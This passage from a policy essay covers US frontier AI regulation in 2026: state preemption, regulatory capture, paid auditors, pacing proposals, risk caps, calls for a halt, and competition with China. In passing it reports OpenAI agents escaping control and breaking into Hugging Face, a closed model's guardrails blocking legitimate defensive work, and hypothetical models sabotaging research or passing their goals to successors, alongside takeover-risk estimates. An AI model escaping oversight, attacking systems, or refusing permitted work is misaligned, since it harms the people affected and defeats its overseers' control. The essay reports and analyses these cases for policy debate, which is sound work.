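In return, states would lose some of their power to make their own rules. The July text would bar them from going beyond the federal rules by placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

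Under the ceiling, states could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate how people use AI. California's current suit against OpenAI cites general laws, so the state could probably still bring one like it. SB 53's protections for whistleblowers also seem to fall outside the three areas. A direct state limit on the size of training runs might too, although companies would certainly challenge one in court.

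But under the July text, the ceiling would last until Congress repealed it. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development more broadly, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. Even that drew a protest letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate in December, still objecting to the three-year version.

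A permanent ceiling would also make the system depend more on a few federal officials. A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and license the assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz worried that nobody could enforce the law if this official were not interested. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue for violations of the federal rules, but they could not write rules that the under secretary had failed to write. The under secretary could raise the size thresholds by regulation, which would exempt more companies, but could not lower them.

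A less noticed provision of the bill would limit the federal government itself. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but an official who found the procedure inadequate could not use another power for the same purpose unless Congress had passed a law that expressly referred to that section of the bill.

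Supporters of a ceiling want companies to face one set of rules, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes as a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the few frontier laws, which are similar to one another and apply mainly to companies that can easily afford lawyers.

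Opponents reply that states have often acted when Congress would not. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called restricting states "a generational mistake". The FRONTIER Act's history supports this objection, because the bill builds on state laws that the ceiling would prevent other states from improving.

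On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the ceiling to a floor, a federal minimum that states with weaker rules or none would have to meet. More protective state laws would survive. Trahan's outline would also let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

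A federal floor would let states keep stronger rules and build on them, but it can be hard to tell which rules are stronger. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clearly more protective than a 15-day one. A state law that requires more frequent audits but lets companies keep the results secret is much harder to rank. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it was not yet clear who would decide such cases.

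A floor also gives companies less reason to support the bill, since they would accept federal duties without escaping state ones. Defenders of a ceiling can argue that Congress won't pass a strong law unless it makes the rules uniform. Accepting a ceiling could be worthwhile, because a rule binding every American developer would most likely have to come from Congress. It would not be worthwhile if Congress then failed to update the law, because states could no longer fill the gap or show Congress what to do next.

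Obernolte has not yet agreed to Trahan's changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The bill will therefore probably need some Republican votes, and keeping the ceiling is one way to win them.

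## Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI helped negotiate the Illinois audit law, and both are trying to influence what Congress does next. Legislators need their help because few people outside these companies understand frontier AI as well. But a company that helps write a rule can bend it in its own favor, which is called regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 legal paper, lists features of AI that make capture likely: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

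### Two kinds of capture

The theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, notes that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. By his account, American oil companies sought limits on imports instead of cash from the Treasury because newcomers would enter the business to share the cash, while a limit on supply protects existing companies.

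A government can often help an established company most by holding back its competitors. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, and a 14,000-pound limit for trucks that served only one. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits were generally looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads specialized in long hauls, on which trucks were weaker competitors.

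Stigler's claim that this happens "as a rule" is too strong, as ProMarket argued in a retrospective fifty years later. The economist Sam Peltzman took the more moderate view that a rule can make people safer and still favor large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples: established firms can afford drug approval more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close.

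Companies can also capture a rule by weakening it. This fits the definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), in which a captured policy must harm the public interest and result from industry influence. Under this definition, a company that persuades legislators to pass a good law has not captured policy, even if it profits.

People who accuse AI companies of capture often don't say which kind they mean, though the two leave different evidence.

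| | Strict rules that burden rivals | Weak rules that spare the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| What leading companies lobby for | Licenses and costly duties | Narrow definitions, self-regulation or no law |
| Whom the rules affect | Small companies and newcomers | Mainly the leaders, with duties they already meet |
| Who objects most | Startups and developers of open models | Safety advocates |
| Result | Fewer new competitors | Little change in how the leaders behave |

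### Sacks's charge

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking strict rules that burden its rivals. He first made the charge in October 2025 and repeated it in August 2026, when he warned against "a DMV for AI", a regulator resembling the state offices that license drivers. He thinks models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraint. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones.

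After Amodei called for pacing in September, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that they *were* the frontier, so they could do this without a government approval process or an antitrust exemption. He added that fear of lawsuits already gave them a selfish reason to slow down, and that insisting on regulation first would show they were making "another bid for regulatory capture".

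But a company that sincerely fears a race would also want a rule that binds its rivals, because slowing down alone achieves much less. So we can't tell from a company's request for regulation whether it is worried about catastrophe or competition. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because the company did what Sacks had told it to, though only for six weeks.

Albergotti thinks Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark mean what they say about the dangers, but sincere people can still propose rules that happen to suit them. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 using laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because legal sellers had to close for the day. Whether the rules Anthropic supports would protect the leading companies depends on who would bear the burden of those rules.

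### What compliance costs, and for whom

Good public figures on the cost of complying with the frontier laws are scarce, but an invented example shows how the cost depends on a company's size. If a company needed 20 more people to write frameworks, run tests and deal with regulators, at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $10 million a year.

| Company's annual revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | Do SB 53's heaviest duties apply? |
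|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | No |
| $501 million | 2% | Yes |
| $65 billion | 0.015% | Yes |

The revenue in the last row is close to Anthropic's annual rate of revenue in August 2026. The threshold exempts the smallest companies, which the duties could otherwise ruin. The burden is then heaviest for a company just above the threshold, but even its cost is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

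Anthropic has supported such thresholds. It endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill exempted startups and smaller companies. The federal framework it proposed in June 2026 would cover only developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This fits another, less quoted observation of Stigler's, that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market because there are many of them. Under the American oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent.

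The lobbying record also counts against Sacks's version of capture. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would harm smaller developers "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed. If these companies had expected strict rules to protect them, they would probably have supported it.

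A law that requires what Anthropic already does could still give it an advantage over OpenAI or Meta. One expert in Wei's study, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may support rules that codify their own practices so that competitors have to match them. This benefits the company commercially, but it isn't necessarily capture, because the public also gains if Meta has to adopt a practice that makes AI safer.

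### Open models are the harder case

Size thresholds do not help a large company that releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models (AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026)). The number of signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 within two weeks. A separate letter on behalf of 179 startups said they need cheap open models, including foreign ones, to survive commercially.

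OpenAI signed the Nvidia letter within days. Anthropic did not, which added to suspicions that it wanted restrictions on products that undercut its own. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that copy models on an industrial scale, and safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. AI Central's *Cui Bono* observes that these proposals match Anthropic's commercial position.

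Stigler thought industries seek rules against substitutes for their products, as butter producers did against margarine. An open model is a substitute for paid access to Claude, and a rule that sets the same requirements for both could still be much harder on the open one. If the law requires developers to block dangerous requests, Anthropic can run classifiers on its own servers, but the developer of an open model can't control what happens on other people's computers. Above some level of capability, the requirement might amount to a ban on open models.

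This difference also makes open models dangerous. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Amodei's main example is biology, where he expects attackers to make a pandemic virus quickly while defenders need years. Supporters of open models have evidence too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with a leading closed model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work, so it turned to an open Chinese model (The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*).

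A rule on open models could benefit both Anthropic and the public, or only Anthropic. A test that applies only to models that reach a stated level of danger is easier to defend than a restriction on openness. Critics of such rules also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and Meta releases such models.

### The case that rules are too weak

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews covered the use of AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted that companies were trying to build barriers.

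The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Companies define which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers and supply their computing power |
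| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold or select what officials learn |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence what the public reads |

Agenda-setting is the channel most relevant to partial measures. Some experts named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples, because a practice that companies publish first can become the default text for a law. Incrementalists such as Karnofsky hope that voluntary practices will become law in this way, but the process also lets companies decide where the discussion starts.

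The counts show what a small group of outsiders considered important in early 2024, when almost no frontier rules existed, but not how much any channel changed a law. Most of the experts did not think companies had yet captured American AI policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues sounded more alarmed in a later paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Two of the most common kinds were attempts to frame the debate and contentious readings of existing laws, such as copyright and antitrust. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. These are mostly arguments for less regulation, which again suggests that capture would lead to weak rules. But under Wei's definition, something counts as capture only if it produces a bad policy, and a count of mechanisms doesn't show that each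 one did.

### Money in Washington

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

The campaign money is larger, and most of it goes to groups that favor light regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put $65 million into its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

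Frontier companies and their executives are thus paying for both sides of the argument, so the industry has not captured policy as a single bloc. Money also buys less influence than people assume. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Meta later took back $25 million of its $65 million. In November 2026, voters elected a Congress more interested in AI safety than the last one.

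### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to congressional offices. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish the findings and hire independent evaluators. The Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model, but only under narrow conditions (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

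The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A federal judge in Washington would decide, and no other agency could suspend the model. The attack on Hugging Face would have been far below this threshold.

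Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes further obstacles. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the text did not tell the judge to weigh the harm from not blocking the model. The bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

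In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a rigorous federal one. Few safety advocates thought this bill was rigorous.

The draft also had strengths. It would let a judge halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and would require a report when a model breaks out and reaches outside systems. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with doing more than other frontier companies. He still judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in its emergency powers and its lack of rulemaking. He added that both are easy for a hostile president to abuse. Mowshowitz reproduces his comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

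Anthropic had recent reason to worry about what officials could do to it. The Trump administration had barred it from the Pentagon in February, and in June had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company in that position might sincerely want strong safety rules and also want to limit the government's power over it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic feared that power more than it feared a government too weak to control everyone.

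Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded two days after the leak that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the company had taken the risk threshold from California law and was willing to reconsider it. He defended requiring a meaningful standard of proof before officials can halt a model, but agreed that it must not be so high that they never use the power. Anthropic was still working on proposals for pacing and for preventing companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

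Sacks attacked the same bill as too broad, saying that its lower threshold for frontier models would catch much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, which few companies would meet. The provisions that drew the most criticism would all make it harder to act against a leading developer, so if the draft is an attempt at capture, its purpose is to keep the rules weak. Congress has not adopted it, and Anthropic agreed under criticism to revise part of it, which is some evidence that public scrutiny works.

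### Who checks the checkers?

Companies can influence the people who apply a law without changing the law itself. An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient with it. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $3 million a year from an AI company for five years, or $15 million in total. If an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, writing it would cost the auditor $6 million on average.

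Anthropic's draft would have let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a good report, but it would not address the auditor's loss in the example, which comes entirely from losing the next contract. Evaluators would also have certified themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

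The opposite worry is that the few competent evaluators are too close to one another and to the companies. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". People in this small field do change jobs, share funders and know each other socially, and METR helped devise the kind of safety framework that Anthropic was the first to adopt. These ties are a reason to check METR's work, but don't show that it is biased. METR has published weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring, and also examines OpenAI.

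Adding evaluators would not necessarily help while companies choose among them. Credit rating agencies, which are also paid by the clients they rate, illustrate the risk. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave more generous ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

Government officials face similar temptations because staff move between government and industry (the "revolving door"). An official who hopes to work for an AI company later has a reason not to antagonize it now, and a company that hires a former official gains contacts and inside knowledge. Two of Wei's experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the tech industry. He became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from EU rules that would have benefited it. One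 expert expected more such moves once rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them.

A complete ban on such moves would deprive governments of people who understand the technology. Waiting periods are a milder remedy. American law already makes an accounting firm wait a year before auditing a company if one of the company's senior finance executives recently worked on its audit while at the firm.

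### Do better designs work?

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required these factories to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment described by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, the regulator changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. It assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accuracy.

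Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. The regulator made most of these changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. A second inspector can also re-measure pollution more easily than the chance that a model will escape control. Still, many AI audit questions are factual, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or left a monitoring system switched off, and a second inspector could check those.

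The proposals for AI go only part of the way.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the standard | Who can ask for another look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | The company | Nobody, since auditors certify themselves | No stated power |
| House draft of June 2026 | The company, from a licensed list | A federal official | The same official, at any time |
| Gujarat experiment | The regulator, at random | The regulator | The regulator, through repeat measurements |

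The June draft, summarized in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), would also require auditors to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors. Licensing would remove the worst auditors, and a licensed auditor that hid a danger could lose its whole business, not just one client. But each company could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

A regulator could fix this by collecting a fee from large developers and assigning auditors itself. New York already plans to fund its AI office from such fees. But an official could assign an unfriendly auditor to a company the president dislikes. Choosing auditors at random from a qualified list would limit that risk, but only if the list is long enough, and in 2026 it would be very short.

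Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for researchers and civil society, and stricter ethics and disclosure rules. These measures address forms of industry influence that auditor rules don't cover, especially agenda-setting. There is little direct evidence that they reduce regulatory capture in AI.

### Reject, redesign or simplify?

Size thresholds are an easy way to keep strict rules from crushing small rivals, and the American frontier laws already have them. Thresholds don't settle the question for open models, where the answer depends on how dangerous the particular model is. So far, the evidence supports fears of weak rules much better than it supports Sacks's charge.

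A rule's weakness is a poor reason to reject it unless the rule blocks a stronger one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the House draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance as written, because it would override so many state laws. Legislators can fix this by deleting the override and keeping the rest.

Simple limits, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training, leave an auditor less to interpret and a company less to argue about, so some people conclude that officials should rely on them. But companies can lobby over the number before it becomes law. One of Wei's experts described attempts to raise the EU's computing thresholds so that the strictest rules would cover fewer models. A limit can also protect incumbents. If it allowed them to keep selling models that already exceeded it, no newcomer could legally build a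 better one. Stigler described this kind of barrier.

A fixed numerical limit also goes out of date. Letting officials revise it would fix that, but companies could then lobby them at any time, and the president could use revisions to hurt companies he dislikes. A reasonable compromise is to let the regulator tighten a limit quickly but require a public vote in Congress to loosen it. A court could hear a company's objection after the limit takes effect. Companies could still lobby for a looser limit, but they would have to do it openly.

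## What would a sufficient rule require, and could it be had?

How strict a common rule must be depends on how dangerous frontier AI is. If the chance of a catastrophe is a few percent, slowing down for a year to work on safety might be enough. If it is 90 percent, probably only a halt of many years would be enough. People who want binding limits disagree about the danger, so their proposals range from a two-month wait to a worldwide ban on training more powerful models.

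### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,224 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz notes that people could therefore sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is time to act.

Amodei signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, so the letter isn't evidence of what most employees think. It does show that senior people at competing companies want a shared way to slow AI development and don't believe they have one.

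### Four ways to slow down

In August the AI Futures Project responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four tentative options for American companies. The project would start with the simplest option and move toward the harder ones, choosing either the second or the third.

| Rule | How officials would enforce it | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop: all computing power goes to serving outside customers | Auditors check that the company trains nothing | Stockpile training data for later |
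| Minimum shares: 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors check the shares, and anyone can read the research | Have a "customer" produce training data and hand it back |
| Older models only: AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors look at what the newer models are doing | Disguise AI research as other work |
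| Risk cap: each company stays below a set level of existential risk per month | Outside assessors with employee-level access estimate the risk | Press the assessors for a lower estimate |

Minimum shares would leave only 5 percent of computing power for making models more capable. Closing the loophole in the table would require companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

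The safety research has to be public because a regulator can't reliably tell it apart from capability research, and many experiments advance both. A company that used its safety share to make models stronger would pay for all of the work and give the results to its competitors. But companies would keep their most valuable code out of published experiments, so the safety work might not apply to their best models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety share at about 5 percent, low enough that little is lost if companies misuse it, and raise it once the rules work.

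Under the bar on recent models, the public would be using each new model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The bar would also delay any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage AI research or shape its successor's goals. It would slow progress most if AI research were about to speed up dramatically. People who doubt such a speedup have less reason to oppose the rule, since by their own forecast it would slow progress only a little.

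A risk cap is the most flexible of the four. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. A risk cap would give the company a reason to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem, whereas a limit on computing power would let it keep using the model, with less research going on around it. Under a risk cap, the company could also choose a safer but less efficient design and get credit for the lower risk.

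In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler version of the second option, a cap on capability research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with a company that spends 64 percent of its computing power on such research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of runaway AI progress by a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up something more durable.

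### How much danger would a risk cap leave?

The AI Futures Project gives an example of what the fourth option might achieve. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. A risk cap might reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this means a takeover risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

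Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1 percent risk of takeover, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42 percent. The 75 percent risk at full speed corresponds to about 2.5 percent per company-month.

Under a monthly cap, total risk grows the longer companies take. By the same arithmetic, if they took 30 months instead of 18 and still ran a 1 percent risk each month, the total would rise to about 60 percent. To hold it at 40 percent, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 0.57 percent a month. A cap on total risk would avoid this problem.

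So even this ambitious rule, which limits every American developer, is partial because it still leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour for an aircraft. The AI Futures Project concedes that a risk of 1 percent a month is enormously high. It chose the number based on how far the United States could slow down alone, not on how much risk people should accept. Gan's common rule lowers the risk to 6 percent, but it involves more than four years of delay and assumes no foreign rivals. All these figures come from assumptions, and the AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about its own.

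By November the group had also become more doubtful that assessors could judge whether a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous models could go ahead "with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares waiting for a model to fail its assessment to braking only at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A limit on computing power is cruder, but companies would find it harder to talk an auditor out of enforcing it.

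### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law, three of which extend existing measures. Companies would assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and officials could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

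The other two would limit speed. A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The agency would also set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards. According to the summary in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan, officials could block such a model even when it posed no imminent danger.

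The wait would delay AI progress by less than Amodei wants. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland estimates that if the wait started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The rest of the delay Amodei wants would have to come from a longer wait or from the capability thresholds, and he has not said where those should be.

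Some critics think the whole package is too permissive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Yoon may underrate the fifth principle, which could stop a model altogether, but his description fits a 60-day wait.

In his essay, Amodei says that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that companies should remain liable for careless harm even if they comply. Charlie Bullock agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it, because the draft bill the company circulated in October was much weaker. He suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. This would let outsiders check Amodei's promise to make such a law one of his top priorities.

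### The case for a halt

Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because he believes companies can build powerful AI safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that companies cannot in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers do not design a modern AI's goals. They train it until it behaves well, and cannot tell what it would pursue in circumstances unlike its training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people would probably end up with goals incompatible with human survival, and would be able to act on them. Developers could not learn from this failure, as engineers normally do, because it would kill everyone.

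On this view, the outcome is the same whichever company or country builds superintelligence first, and slowing the race does not change it. Soares thought the employees' letter was decent but too soft. He compared its opening, about a better future that "is not guaranteed", to engineers discussing better commutes over a bridge that some experts thought was more than 90 percent likely to collapse. He also asked what good "security measures" would be against a machine that keeps improving itself.

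The disagreement is mainly about whether safety methods that work on today's models will keep working on much stronger ones. Many alignment researchers think they learn most from testing their ideas on the best models available, so a long halt would leave them studying outdated systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think the test that matters comes when an AI is first able to overpower people, and that success on weaker models is poor evidence that the methods will work then. The attack on Hugging Face fits both views. OpenAI learned from a misaligned system before the system could do serious damage, but the company had not foreseen the escape or noticed it in time.

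Supporters of a halt have proposed several versions.

- MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement in 2025, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, and monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.
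- In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years through hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips, which run existing ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

The hardware plan would also have to control the chips already in data centers, because they could still train new models. The Sanders–Casar ban would have to specify how officials recognize superintelligence before a company builds it, a problem that a limit on training avoids.

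Lifland takes a position between these and Amodei's. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

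### Would China win?

Any law that Congress passes would bind only companies under American jurisdiction. HotAir raises this objection, noting that Chinese companies released new models nearly every month in 2026. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, and one close score is weak evidence of the average gap.

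ChinaTalk's estimate that America leads by six to seven months is based on model release dates. Its author would add about two months because American companies hold back their best models longer than Chinese companies do. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because it would have nothing new to copy.

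Suppose American companies lead by six months, and Chinese companies working on their own would need twelve months to reach the current American level. Chinese companies would be advancing at roughly half the full American speed, so American companies could slow to about half speed without losing ground to a rival that could not copy them. In practice, Chinese companies would keep copying whatever American companies released, so they would close some of the gap.

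The evidence on copying is indirect. ChinaTalk relies partly on the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that the top American companies have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but the institute thinks China makes up about half of it by training on American models' answers. Companies that are behind can also buy older training data cheaply.

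American companies are now making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defenses have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects copiers to find ways around the defenses. If the defenses hold, China will copy less, so an American slowdown will slow it less. But China will also start further behind, so American companies have room to slow down whether or not the defenses hold.

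The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. A country that steals a model's parameters gets everything its developer achieved by racing, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a hostile state. If these companies slowed down and improved their security, they could have a larger lead when it matters most. That benefit depends on the security improvements, which is a reason to attach security requirements to any slowdown.

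In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues against giving up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He says each country drops safeguards for fear of the other, and both become less secure. One of his main points is that leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country that weakens its rules to stay ahead gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage.

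Abiri's premise about the American lead is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's. If the lead is short and fragile, racing to preserve it makes little sense, but the United States also has little time to slow down alone. A one-year lead would give it a year to do so. Neither assumption supports a unilateral American slowdown lasting many years, so anyone who thinks safety needs that long has to favor an agreement with China.

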